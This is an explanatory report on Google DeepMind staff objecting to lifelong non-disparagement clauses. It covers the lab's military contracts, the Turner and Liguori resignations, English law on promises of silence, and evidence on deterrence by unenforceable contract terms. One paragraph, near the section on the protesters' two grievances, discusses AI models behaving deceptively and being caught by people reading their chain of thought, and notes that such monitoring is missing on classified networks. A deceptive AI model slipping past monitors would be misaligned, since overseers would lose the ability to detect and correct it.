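# Google DeepMind's non-disparagement clauses and the London staff's call for a right to warn about AI risks

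## What the November 2026 report said

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. It started as an independent British company, which Google acquired in 2014, and is still based in London. Its researchers build Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models, and work on narrower engineering problems. For *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) interviewed a London engineer who had worked on routing power through the electrical grid. Fortune (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, who cofounded the lab and led it for years, gave up the title of chief executive in August 2026 to become chairman.

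On 3 November 2026 The Washington Post reported that researchers in the London lab were objecting to a clause in their employment contracts that forbids them to criticise Google in public, even after they leave. The researchers want Google to remove the clause, arguing that it keeps them from warning people about the risks of the technology they build. Campaigners call the freedom to tell outsiders about serious AI risks without punishment a right to warn. It can be granted by contract, company policy or law.

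Current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already argued for such a right in a 2024 open letter, which Insurance Business summarises in *Experts warn of 'human extinction' if risks of AI ignored*. They wrote that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account. If they are right, a contract term that keeps employees quiet harms the public as well as the employees.

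### Four kinds of restraint

The dispute concerns a non-disparagement clause, a contract term by which someone promises not to criticise a company, even if the criticism is true or already public. If an engineer bound by such a clause leaves Google and tells a radio interviewer that the company was wrong to sign a widely reported military contract, she breaks that promise even though she has given away no secret and told no lie.

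A confidentiality clause, by contrast, forbids sharing secret information but does not restrict opinions or public facts, so the radio interview would not have breached it. The same engineer would breach it if she gave a journalist the unpublished results of a safety test, even if the results made Google look good and she added no criticism.

A non-compete clause restricts where people work, not what they say. It might keep the engineer from joining a rival lab for six months after she leaves. English courts enforce such clauses only as far as they reasonably protect a legitimate business interest, so employers usually limit them to months. A court would almost certainly refuse to enforce a lifelong non-compete.

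Defamation law lets people and companies sue over false statements that damage their reputation. It applies to anyone, whether or not they have signed a contract. If the engineer falsely announced that Google had faked a safety test, Google could sue her. In England and Wales, the Defamation Act 2013 requires a company to show that the statement caused, or was likely to cause, serious financial loss. The Act also gives the speaker a defence if the statement was substantially true or, under certain conditions, if it was honest opinion.

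Defamation law already allows Google to sue anyone over damaging falsehoods. The non-disparagement clause extends Google's reach to true statements and honestly held opinions, which are what a useful warning would consist of.

Much of the coverage lost these distinctions. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* put "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement, a promise of confidentiality) in its headline. Breese (2026), in *‘Nice face of the devil’*, an interview for the British site openDemocracy, used "NDA" and "lifetime non-disparagement agreement" for the same clause. A Brazilian account, Jornal 24 Horas' *Funcionários do Google querem ‘revelar a verdade sobre a IA’* (2026), referred to confidentiality agreements in its opening sentence but later used the Portuguese term for a non-disparagement clause. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're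 Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, used the right name but described the clause as stopping workers from disclosing unflattering information, which is closer to confidentiality. Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) avoided the error by using "gag clause", but that phrase is too vague to show what the clause restricts.

Calling a non-disparagement clause an NDA changes what the staff seem to be asking for. Removing the clause would release no secrets, because any duty of confidentiality would still apply. But companies have decent reasons to keep secrets, and a reader who hears that AI researchers want to escape an NDA may well picture them publishing model designs, or instructions that a criminal could use, and side with Google.

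The confusion can also make the staff's demand look more powerful than it is. The A.V. Club writes that DeepMind's contracts stop staff both from criticising the company and from sharing what they know about the dangers of AI. The Post reported only the first restriction. The second would depend largely on confidentiality terms. If those cover unpublished test results, the results would stay secret even after the non-disparagement clause was removed. The signatories of the 2024 letter complained instead of "broad confidentiality agreements".

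A warning may well breach both the non-disparagement clause and confidentiality rules. An engineer who says that Google released a model after it failed an internal test has criticised the company and revealed a secret. Removing the non-disparagement clause would lift the restriction on her criticism but not the one on disclosing the test result. It would do more for someone whose warning rests on public facts, or on a professional judgement that she can explain without confidential material.

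### One contract and two employees

The Post examined one employment contract and interviewed two current employees of Google's AI division, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports that both spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. Outlets in at least three languages retold the story within days, but they all relied on the Post for the contract and the interviews, so their coverage adds little to the evidence.

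The contract supports the central claim. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish account that attributes its information carefully, reports that the obligation in the contract continued after employment ended and had no expiry date. This is why many headlines used the word "lifetime". The word is fair, because a promise with no end date binds for life unless something else ends it, but it describes the clause's effect and may not appear in the clause itself.

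The Post's reporting has some outside support. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned in October over Google's military work, told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for life, Radar Digital reports. She spoke under her own name, at some legal risk. Together, the document and her statement leave little reason to doubt that the clause exists.

The evidence for how widely the ban applies is weaker, because it comes from what employees have told reporters. After Liguori spoke out, colleagues in Britain checked their own contracts, and many found the same restriction, according to Jornal 24 Horas. International Business Times writes more cautiously that "some" London employees have such contracts. Wilkins writes that many signed as a condition of getting the job. The A.V. Club attributes the ban to the lab's staff without qualification, which is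 more than one contract and two interviews can support. Google says it has removed the ban on criticism after employment from its contracts for new hires. This makes it more likely that the ban was widespread, since a company would hardly need to revise its standard terms to remove a clause it had negotiated with a few individuals.

The Post also reported that dozens of employees discussed the contracts on an internal communication platform, a figure Spider's Web attributes to one of the two employees. Some participants criticised the clause openly. Others posted emojis alluding to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, George Orwell's novel about a state that watches its citizens and polices what they say. Taking part in a discussion is not the same as backing a demand, and emojis are weak evidence of opinion. Still, dozens of people discussed a contract term where their employer could presumably read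 it, which suggests that more than two employees were unhappy with it.

Google has told staff that it does not enforce the ban against former employees, but they want the wording removed from the contracts they have already signed. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that those contracts were unchanged on 5 November. The A.V. Club describes researchers as petitioning their bosses. Radar Digital and Spider's Web describe pressure and a demand but don't mention a signed text or a count of supporters, so there may not have been a formal petition.

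### Why the staff want to speak

One employee told the Post that AI is highly consequential and changing very fast, and that the public "wants to know and deserves to know". The employee added that people often learn of harms and potential harms only because someone inside speaks up. Jornal 24 Horas quotes a source who said that AI is not an ordinary technology because of how much it could affect humanity and democracy.

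Radar Digital reports that the researchers also expect the mere possibility of legal consequences to make people censor themselves, even about risks that matter to everyone. One employee suspected that the clauses were meant to do this: "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." Nothing in the reported evidence confirms this inference about Google's motives, and companies often carry old wording from one contract to the next without much thought. But the staff's complaint does not depend on proving intent, because a clause can frighten people whatever its drafters intended.

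The claim that insiders are often the public's only source is harder to assess. People at Google DeepMind do warn about AI with no apparent breach of contract. Jornal 24 Horas notes that the head of the lab warned in October about serious incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. But such a warning concerns AI in general and doesn't criticize Google. The staff's complaint is strongest when the danger comes from something Google has done, because warning about it also means criticizing Google.

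The Brazilian account also repeats the Post's observation that few people at Google have joined the recent calls to slow AI development, which have come mainly from executives and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. The clause may explain this, but it could equally be that Google's researchers are less worried, or that a large, long-established company has a more reserved culture. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what the researchers would say if they were free to speak.

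Spider's Web objects to the staff's whole position on the grounds that criticising an employer does not make employees impartial judges, and that they may misjudge a risk or lack the wider business context. This is true, and it is a good reason for journalists and regulators to test what insiders tell them. But it is a rather weak defence of the clause, because outsiders cannot test a warning they never hear, and Google could still answer its critics in public without the clause.

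The employees' anonymity shows that they feared retaliation, but not how much of that fear came from the non-disparagement clause. At most companies, current employees who talk to the press without permission risk their jobs, with or without such a clause. Spider's Web nonetheless finds it telling that people had to hide their names in an article about freedom to speak. Better evidence comes from a 21 October post by the machine-learning researcher Andreas Kirsch, which Ette Media reproduces. Two weeks before the Post's report, Kirsch wrote that staff were scared to speak out about AI safety and AI in warfare because of their contracts.

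### What is not public

Radar Digital noted on 5 November that nobody has disclosed how many people the clause binds. "Dozens" is an estimate of how many people joined a conversation. Some of them may have contracts without the clause, and many people who do have it may have stayed out of the discussion or left the company years ago. Former employees matter because the clause is unusual in that it still applies after people leave.

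It is also unknown when Google first used the clause or exactly when the terms for new hires changed, so it is unclear which employees joined under the old terms. Liguori joined in May 2023, according to Breese, which suggests that Google was still using the clause then, unless she agreed to it later.

The full text of the clause has not been published, and a summary leaves out details that affect what it prohibits. It might cover only statements about Google, or also statements about its products, executives and customers. The wording would also determine whether it covers implied criticism, such as a researcher saying that all the leading AI companies are moving too fast. The contract may also contain an exception for whistleblowing, which UK law protects to some extent regardless of the contract. An employee who knew of a clearly written exception would have less to fear than one who had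 seen only a flat prohibition.

The largest gap is the lack of detail about the risks themselves. Wilkins introduces the staff as people with important information to share, but in the remarks quoted they talk about the importance of AI and the public's interest in it. They mention no failed test, concealed accident or dangerous capability. Liguori objected to military contracts whose existence was already public. The published evidence doesn't show whether the employees know of something worse and are keeping quiet, as the clause and their duty of confidentiality would both require, or have nothing particular to reveal and just want to be able to say what they think of their employer's work.

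## How the protest began

Staff at Google DeepMind protested against Google's contracts with armed forces before they objected to their own employment contracts. Their model was the 2018 revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage and help select targets. Roughly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in it, and several resigned. Google chose not to renew the contract and adopted AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that the episode also left Google wary of any project for the American defence industry.

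### The pledges and their removal

In May 2024, nearly 200 people at DeepMind, about 5% of the lab, signed a letter arguing that Google's military contracts broke those principles. They asked the company to end the contracts, review how military customers used DeepMind's technology and set up a new governance body, according to Hale's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. TIME, which obtained the letter, described a dispute between Google's AI lab, which had pledged never to work on military technology, and its cloud business, which was selling the lab's AI to governments and their armed forces. Armies could therefore end up using work that DeepMind researchers had done only for civilian purposes.

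The complaint covered Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google supplies cloud computing to the Israeli state. Google told Hale that Nimbus was for government ministries using its ordinary commercial cloud, and that the work was not directed at classified or military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence. One signatory complained to TIME that the statement was so "specifically unspecific" that staff learned nothing from it.

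In February 2025 Google deleted its pledges on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, then the lab's chief executive, co-wrote the blog post that announced the change and justified it by pointing to a global competition for leadership in AI. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change, as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) recounts. The staff lost their best argument, because they could no longer hold Google to its own rules, as they could in 2024, and had to persuade it to adopt different ones.

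One engineer handed out flyers at DeepMind's London offices accusing Google of providing military AI to forces committing genocide. He also emailed colleagues about the dropped pledge and urged them to join a union. He has since brought a legal claim against Google, according to BHRRC, a group that tracks companies' human rights records. He says that Google unfairly dismissed him and that his emails and leaflets were whistleblowing, so his objection to military work has also become a dispute about what employees may say. Google DeepMind disputes his account, and had concluded after meetings with him that he had resigned.

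### The Pentagon contract

The next confrontation began with a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, a rival AI developer. Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to give up contract terms that prohibited mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon cut ties with the company. Google was then negotiating its own agreement to put Gemini on classified military networks, and many of its employees wanted Google to insist on similar limits.

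In late April more than 600 Google employees, from DeepMind, Google Cloud and other divisions, wrote to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) reports that they wanted him to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon, disclose existing defence contracts and create a standing ethics board that included employees. Much classified work has nothing to do with weapons, but the signatories wanted Google to refuse all of it because, they argued, the company could not see what its customer did on a secret network. Harmful uses might occur, they wrote, "without our knowledge or the power to stop them." More than 20 directors and vice-presidents signed openly, but the total number of signatories was less than a sixth of the number who had signed in 2018.

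Google signed the contract within hours of the letter becoming public, according to IBTimes UK. The contract lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Google described it as an amendment to an existing contract.

How much the contract prohibits is disputed. IBTimes UK writes that it bars the use of Gemini for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without human oversight. According to press reports quoted in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, by Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned over the deal, the parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" those purposes without appropriate human oversight and control. Turner considers this non-binding, and it is certainly weaker than a plain prohibition, for which lawyers would normally write "shall not". Google also has no right to veto lawful operational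 decisions, and must help adjust the model's safety settings and filters when the government asks. Even if a court read "should not" as an obligation, Google would struggle to discover a breach.

Pentagon officials argue that the armed forces should be free to use commercial AI in any way the law allows, which gives them flexibility within legal limits. Turner responds that the law has not kept up with the technology. Legislators wrote surveillance law before AI could turn huge collections of data into profiles of individuals, so much of what worries him may be legal.

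On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google told the BBC that it checks public-sector contracts against its AI principles and acceptable-use policies, and that employees have channels for raising concerns. Its revised principles still call for human oversight, testing and respect for international law and human rights.

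Hassabis has defended the approach in interviews that Turner quotes. He argues that the world has become more dangerous, that democratic values may not win out and that AI companies therefore need to work with governments. He denies that Google's principles have changed, saying the fundamental test was always whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm. He also doubts the value of fixed rules, because people who set them years in advance will probably get them wrong.

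That last point is somewhat persuasive because the technology changes so fast. But the 2018 principles listed things Google would not do, and the 2025 version removed that list, so it is hard to accept that nothing changed. Some evidence suggests that Google's internal reviews can stop a project. Turner cites a Bloomberg report that in February the company dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an ethics review, although its official reason was a lack of resources. The classified contract is harder to review because reviewers cannot weigh the harms of uses they never hear about.

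Some employees immediately criticised the deal in public under their own names. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, posted that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to hold his job. Sofia Liguori, the London engineer who would later resign, told Bloomberg that Google had responded to workers' concerns by asking them to trust its leaders. In May their UK colleagues began a campaign for union recognition. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, describes it as a bid for the first union at a leading AI lab.

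### What Turner proposed

Turner, who worked in the San Francisco area, had spent the months before the deal trying to change it from inside the company. His campaign began in January over a different customer, the US Department of Homeland Security, after federal officers killed at least two people. He learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved and emailed three of its most senior executives to object, but none replied. When the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became public, he turned to the military negotiations.

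Turner's main target was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and one of the leaders of the Gemini project. Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind itself had all signed a 2018 pledge never to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner reasoned that Google would be reluctant to lose Dean, so Dean's threat to resign might achieve what hundreds of signatures could not. He organised a petition asking Dean to block any deal that crossed basic limits, and about 250 people in DeepMind and Google's research division signed it. Dean did take one public step, signing a court brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon.

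Turner then took holiday to write a 25-page framework that Google could use as a counter-offer. It set two standards. The first barred the military from using Google's AI in systems that select and attack targets unless humans had appropriate control over each engagement. It exempted logistics, research and defences against incoming munitions. The second barred anyone from using the AI to comb through bulk data and produce intelligence on people of any nationality who were not already specific subjects of an investigation.

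The framework also covered enforcement, which the eventual contract mostly left out. A neutral auditor, acceptable to both sides, would check compliance with the targeting standard. If a government insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask for the legal memoranda explaining why the intended uses were lawful, and could decline any uses that failed its standards. The chief scientist would appoint a seven-member review body to advise on contracts. The cloud business would hold two seats, and the body could delay a deal by at most ten days.

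The review body could not veto anything, but a yearly report would tell all of Google's AI employees if executives had overruled it. Turner wanted to make it awkward for the company to abandon its standards quietly, as he believed it had done in 2025. He consulted outside experts, including a specialist in military law who told him the framework was "actually pretty good".

Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body. Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner messaged Hassabis, who told him to have two of the lab's senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They read his message without answering. After he reminded them, one sent him to more junior colleagues, who liked the framework but warned that he would not hear back for months. Turner went back to the senior pair, explained that the Pentagon's timetable was much shorter and offered to fly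 to London to answer questions. They did not reply, and by the end of the month Google had signed.

Turner resigned and published his account in July 2026, and *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) brought it to a wider audience that month. The account gives only his side, and he is fairly open about its limits. He withholds most private conversations, tells readers to discount what they cannot verify and accepts that the policy staff may have had a legitimate reason for their silence. His belief that Dean never threatened to resign is a guess from the terms of the contract, and Dean might have made the threat without getting his way. The Pentagon also seems unlikely to have accepted the framework, because it had just broken with Anthropic over similar limits, although Google could then have declined the contract.

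Turner was free to publish all this. He worked in California, whereas the reported lifelong ban on criticism concerns contracts in Britain.

### Liguori and Project Nimbus

Liguori's first objections concerned Israel, not the Pentagon. She had trained in theoretical physics and worked on AI for video games before joining DeepMind, and she says she knew nothing about Project Nimbus at the time. Her team looked for socially useful applications of AI, and her work on the electrical grid aimed to save energy and cut carbon emissions.

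Google and Amazon signed the $1.2 billion Nimbus contract in 2021. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that the contract forbids both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular parts of the government. Like the later Pentagon agreement, it therefore limits Google's ability to refuse a use that it comes to regret. Training materials leaked in 2022 showed that Israeli state bodies, including the defence ministry, had access to Google's tools for detecting faces and tracking objects. Google's statement about what the work is "directed at" is loose enough that this access does not directly contradict it.

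Liguori followed the war in Gaza while on maternity leave with her first child. Hamas had killed about 1,200 people in Israel in October 2023, and Israeli military officials have since put the number killed in Gaza at 70,000. She regards the war as a genocide and came to believe that her employer was complicit. When she returned to work in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues to ask how a team devoted to AI for good could fail to even mention Nimbus.

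Liguori asked to discuss the contract at a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. She then began posting links to news articles in the company's internal channels. According to Liguori, Google deleted the posts that contained the word "genocide", saying they broke an internal rule against "aggressive language". The public account of these deletions comes from her, though Breese's outlet has seen the letter to her team. The word is central to her allegation, which is very hard to state under a rule that removes it, though an employer has some reason to keep office discussion civil.

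Two months after Liguori returned, leaked documents suggested that Google and Amazon had agreed to use a secret code to tip off Israel if a foreign authority ordered them to hand over Israeli data. She stayed because she believed she could do more from inside, and she signed the April letter to Pichai. She changed her mind because of the Pentagon contract. Biddle reports that she stopped work the day after Google announced it, using sick leave and holiday, and she formally resigned on 20 October 2026. In her parting letter, she told colleagues she no longer believed their technology would benefit society overall.

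Another researcher, Kirsch, had resigned earlier in October than Liguori, according to EconoTimes, which relayed the BBC's reporting. He told the BBC that Google's governance and oversight were not good enough for the safe use of AI in military and classified settings. The BBC also reported that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, but did not say how many.

Up to this point Liguori had risked her job, which she had been prepared to lose. Criticising Google after she left meant risking a lawsuit, because her contract forbade it for life. "Being sued by Google is different," she told Breese. She was an engineer with a small child and no employer, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, is among the most valuable in the world. She still gave interviews, and later told Ette Media that the limits people perceive are not always the real ones and that even one person who breaks the rules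 can make a difference.

An employee who resigned gave interviews that led colleagues to reread their own contracts. People who had taken no part in the campaigns over Nimbus or the Pentagon could find that they too had promised never to criticise Google. Within two weeks of her resignation, The Washington Post reported on a staff protest about the non-disparagement clause.

### One grievance or two

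The subject had broadened by the time of the November protest, which The A.V. Club and International Business Times UK presented as being about the freedom to discuss AI risks in general. Liguori had resigned over what Google was already doing, and Biddle contrasts her with the researchers who have left AI companies because they fear that AI might one day turn against humanity. In her interview with Ette Media, Liguori argued that the greatest danger may come when AI works exactly as designed, rather than when it fails or escapes human control.

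The complaints about Google's military contracts and its non-disparagement clause are separate, and an employee can hold either without the other. An engineer might support the contracts and still want to warn people that Google's next model is unsafe. Google could also resolve one complaint without the other, for example by deleting the clause and keeping its military customers.

Nothing reported shows that the November protesters chose the broader subject because it attracts more sympathy, and the emphasis may have come from journalists. But Google's internal campaigners have trimmed their demands for tactical reasons before. Many who signed the petition to Dean opposed warrantless surveillance of people anywhere, but they left this out of the main text to improve their chances, a decision Turner now regrets.

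Turner also explains how military use is connected to the risk of losing control of AI. One of the best ways to catch a model behaving deceptively is for trained people to read its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Google's staff cannot see that text on a classified network, and Turner expects that the military will not have suitable people reading it by default. He is partly guessing about how Google delivers the model, and the armed forces could train their own monitors. But if he is right, malfunctions will be especially hard to notice in some of the most dangerous places to use AI.

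Liguori fears what armed forces will do with the technology, and she objects that Google is giving away "any monitoring power" along with it. Kirsch also complained about oversight, and his October post mentioned AI safety and warfare together.

Staff have also struggled to get either concern addressed inside the company. The 2024 signatories asked for a governance body, the April signatories for an ethics board and Turner for a review body, but there is no report that Google created any of them. Liguori could not get Nimbus onto the agenda of a team meeting. Employees who have run out of internal options can give up, leave or speak publicly, and the clause makes it harder to speak publicly on any subject.

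The staff have two grievances about AI and one about speech, and they can agree on the speech grievance without settling the other two. The difference between the two AI grievances would still matter if Google or Parliament granted a right to warn, because a right that covered only hidden or illegal dangers might not have protected Liguori. She was criticising contracts that were public knowledge and that Google considers lawful.

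## How a lifelong ban on criticism works, and why it can deter even if it is unenforceable

It is unclear whether Google could lawfully use the clause against its staff, according to InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Post's report. Sofia Liguori therefore could not have known, when she began giving interviews about Google, whether the company would win if it sued her. English judges have ruled on promises to stay silent before, but mostly in cases about secret information or settled lawsuits, whereas the DeepMind clause is a term that people accept when they take a job.

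### What Google would have to prove

English law normally governs a contract for a job in London, and it treats the clause as an ordinary promise: the employee agrees not to criticise Google in exchange for employment and pay. To win a claim for breach, Google would have to show that she agreed to the term, that it still applied when she spoke and that her words fell within it. Each need only be more likely than not. Whether her words fell within the term would depend on its exact wording, which nobody has published.

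Truth would not be a defence, because Google would be suing over a broken promise rather than a false statement, as it would in defamation. Google would not have to prove serious financial loss, and it would have six years to sue, where a libel claimant normally has one. Each new article would be a new breach.

If Google won, it could ask for damages to compensate for any loss the breach caused. It would have to identify money it had lost because of the article, such as revenue from a cancelled contract. That would be hard for a company of Google's size, and a claimant who proves a breach but no loss usually gets a token sum.

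An injunction would probably be more useful to Google. This court order could require the researcher to take the article down and never repeat the criticism. If the researcher disobeyed it, a judge could impose a fine or a prison sentence for contempt of court.

Legal costs add to the risk, because in English civil cases the loser usually pays most of the winner's legal bill as well as their own. An individual who lost to one of the world's richest companies could owe far more in legal costs than in damages. Even if she won, she would seldom recover everything she had spent.

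### How courts weigh a promise of silence

Section 12 of the Human Rights Act 1998 requires courts to consider free expression before making any order that might affect it, including one to enforce such a promise. To stop an article before trial, Google would have to satisfy the judge that it was likely to show at trial that publication should not be allowed. The barristers' chambers 11KBW notes that the Court of Appeal, in a trade mark dispute, took "likely" to mean more likely than not. A case can take years to reach trial, and a warning blocked until then may be useless.

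The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Mionis v Democratic Press* (2017) is the best guide to what happens at trial. A Greek newspaper had published 18 articles linking the businessman Sabby Mionis to a leaked list of Swiss bank accounts, and he sued for libel in London. In a 2013 settlement, he dropped his claim and the newspaper promised never again to publish anything that referred to him or his immediate family, except fair reports of court cases and parliamentary inquiries. Within months it ran two more articles that did not name him but contained enough clues to identify him. It later accepted that these broke the promise.

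The newspaper argued that the promise was too wide and that enforcing it would disproportionately restrict free expression. Mionis replied that the newspaper had given up its right to free expression when it signed, so section 12 was irrelevant. The Court of Appeal rejected his argument, holding that section 12 applies even to a contract between private parties and that a judge can take account of the public's interest in receiving information. But it also held that a voluntary agreement carries great weight, and that when people settle a lawsuit with expert legal advice on both sides, a court needs a strong case to refuse to enforce their agreement. The court granted the injunction and sent the question of damages back to the High Court.

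*Mionis v Democratic Press SA and others*, a case summary by the chambers 5RB, warns that rich claimants may now demand silence as a condition of settling. Barristers from 5RB appeared on both sides of the case.

Google could cite *Mionis*, but the DeepMind clause differs from that settlement in ways that should help the researcher. The newspaper had lawyers, knew what it wanted to print, and gave up the freedom to print it to end a lawsuit. The judges saw no obvious inequality between the parties. A new recruit has no dispute to settle, cannot know what she may later want to criticise, and probably hasn't paid a lawyer to read the contract. *Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) found that only about 10% of US employees with a non-compete negotiate over it, and recruits seem unlikely to bargain harder over a ban on criticism.

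Two older decisions that the judges reviewed in *Mionis* also favour her. In 1989 the European Commission of Human Rights decided, on the facts before it, that an employment contract was not enough by itself to waive an employee's freedom of expression, although people could in principle agree to do so. In 2001 London Regional Transport tried to suppress a report that criticised plans to bring private companies into the Underground. The Court of Appeal allowed publication of an edited version that contained no real commercial secrets. Lord Justice Sedley, one of the judges, saw nothing to justify stifling public debate by enforcing "a bare contractual obligation of silence". A non-disparagement clause fits that description, since separate terms protect Google's secrets.

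Employers have won cases too, usually when secrets or settlements were involved. In 2006 the Court of Appeal ruled for Prince Charles after an employee passed his private journals to a newspaper, and it gave weight to her breach of a contractual duty of confidence. In 2018 the court temporarily stopped The Telegraph from publishing information about a businessman whose employees had signed non-disclosure agreements to settle complaints of misconduct (UK Human Rights Blog, *Philip Green and non-disclosure agreements*, 2018).

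A judge would probably be more sceptical of the DeepMind clause than of the settlement in *Mionis*, especially if the criticism was serious and rested on public facts. Whistleblowing law would also void the clause for some disclosures. But a researcher deciding whether to publish would be relying on arguments that Google could contest for years.

### A promise with no end date

The newspaper's promise in *Mionis* had no end date either, so a court may enforce a permanent promise of silence. But the newspaper objected to how much the promise covered, not how long it lasted. That promise also concerned one man and his close relatives, while the DeepMind clause protects a huge company whose conduct in 2050 nobody can foresee.

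Duties of confidence can also last indefinitely, but they normally lapse once the information becomes public. A ban on criticism, by contrast, would still apply when every fact behind the criticism was decades old and widely known.

The researcher might rely on restraint of trade, the doctrine under which courts refuse to enforce excessive non-competes, but it is unclear how far it applies to bans on criticism. The Court of Appeal applied it to one in 1915, in *Neville v Dominion of Canada News*. A magazine that advised buyers of Canadian land had promised not to comment on a company selling such land, and in return the company's director forgave part of the magazine's debt. The judges held that the promise was an excessive restraint of trade and against public policy. In *Mionis* the Court of Appeal played down this precedent, describing the deal as close to a bribe to hide shady business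 practices.

The magazine's business was publishing comment, whereas an engineer can build software for another company without ever criticising Google. The doctrine might help her more if she became a journalist or an independent auditor of AI systems. If a court did apply the doctrine, a lifelong ban would be hard to justify. The judge could not shorten the ban to, say, two years, because English courts may delete words from an excessive restraint but not add new ones.

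### Why a small risk can be enough

Suppose a former researcher has written an accurate article criticising Google, for which a magazine will pay her £500. All the figures in this example are invented. She has £550,000, most of it in her home. She thinks there is a 2% chance that Google will sue and, if it does, a 40% chance that it will win.

Her own lawyers would cost £200,000. If she won, she would recover all but £60,000 of this. If she lost, she would also owe £300,000 for Google's lawyers and £10,000 in damages, making £510,000 in all.

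| Outcome | Chance | Cost to her | Chance × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google does not sue | 98% | £0 | £0 |
| Google sues and loses | 1.2% | £60,000 | £720 |
| Google sues and wins | 0.8% | £510,000 | £4,080 |
| Average cost | | | £4,800 |

On average, publishing costs her almost ten times her fee, even though Google will almost certainly do nothing. The average understates the problem because she could lose her home. Economists often model caution by assuming that losing a given share of one's wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth. On that assumption, she would pay about £12,000 to remove the risk, which is two and a half times the average cost.

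Suppose Google's promise not to enforce the ban against former employees persuades her to cut her estimate of the chance of a lawsuit from 2% to 0.2%. The average cost falls to £480, slightly less than her fee, but she would still pay about £1,200 to avoid the risk, so the fee alone would not justify publishing.

People also publish for other reasons. Liguori, for example, did not give interviews for the fee. But most of the benefit of a warning goes to the public, while the author bears the legal risk alone and can avoid it by saying nothing. If a hundred former researchers reason this way, they all stay silent without Google filing a lawsuit. The few who do speak will tend to be the bravest, angriest or richest, and they may not be the best informed.

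The real risk may be smaller than in the example. Suing a former employee over a true article would bring it many more readers, which gives Google a good reason not to sue. She might also find lawyers willing to work for free. But she has to decide before she knows whether Google will sue or whether she can find such lawyers.

### Evidence from non-competes

Economists have studied how unenforceable contract terms affect behaviour, mainly through US non-competes, which some states enforce and others do not. California has refused to enforce them since 1872, yet 29.3% of firms based there used them for all their workers, according to a 2019 study cited by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank.

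*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used a national survey of about 11,500 people to compare states that enforce non-competes with states that do not. In both groups of states, people with a non-compete were less likely to change jobs, and those who did move were more likely to join a company that did not compete with their old employer. Even where the clause was unenforceable, employees often gave it as an important reason for declining a competitor's offer.

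An earlier draft, *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (2018), reports that 41.4% of surveyed workers who had turned down an offer from a competitor said their non-compete was a factor. Among those whose employer did not know about the offer, workers who were certain that the employer would sue and that a court would enforce the clause were 54 percentage points more likely to cite it. The state's actual law made almost no difference. Employers who did learn of an offer reminded the employee about the non-compete 40% of the time, and workers who were reminded were 39 percentage points more likely to cite it.

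These are correlations from a single survey, and people do not always know why they turned down a job. Employers may also have sent reminders to the employees they most expected to leave. But *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (Prescott and Starr, 2024) offers an explanation for the gap between beliefs and law: employees tend to believe that even clearly unenforceable non-competes are enforceable. According to Daniel Barnhizer's 2023 review of Prescott and Starr's work for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new research, about 75% of employees in states that enforce non-competes thought that their state did, and so did about 70% of employees in states that do not.

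The mistake can also sustain itself, because employees who wrongly thought their non-compete was enforceable put less effort into looking for work at competitors, who might have corrected them. Some employers may encourage the mistake. Among otherwise similar employees with a competing offer, 71% of those with an unenforceable clause received a reminder about it, compared with about a third of the others.

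Prescott and Starr also told some employees what the law was. This changed their beliefs and what they expected to do, but the unenforceable clause still factored into whether they would take a new job. Some may have doubted what they read, felt that they ought to keep a promise, or feared a lawsuit even though they expected to win it.

*Clause and Effect* (2026), an experiment by Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, gives firmer evidence of cause and effect. They worked with a finance company that made about 14,000 offers of short-term work to freelance recruiters, and randomly varied whether the contract had no non-compete, a prominent one on the first page or one buried on page seven. Every contract had a confidentiality clause. Few people noticed the buried non-compete. Of those who opened the contract, a third skipped page seven, and the median reader spent about two seconds on it.

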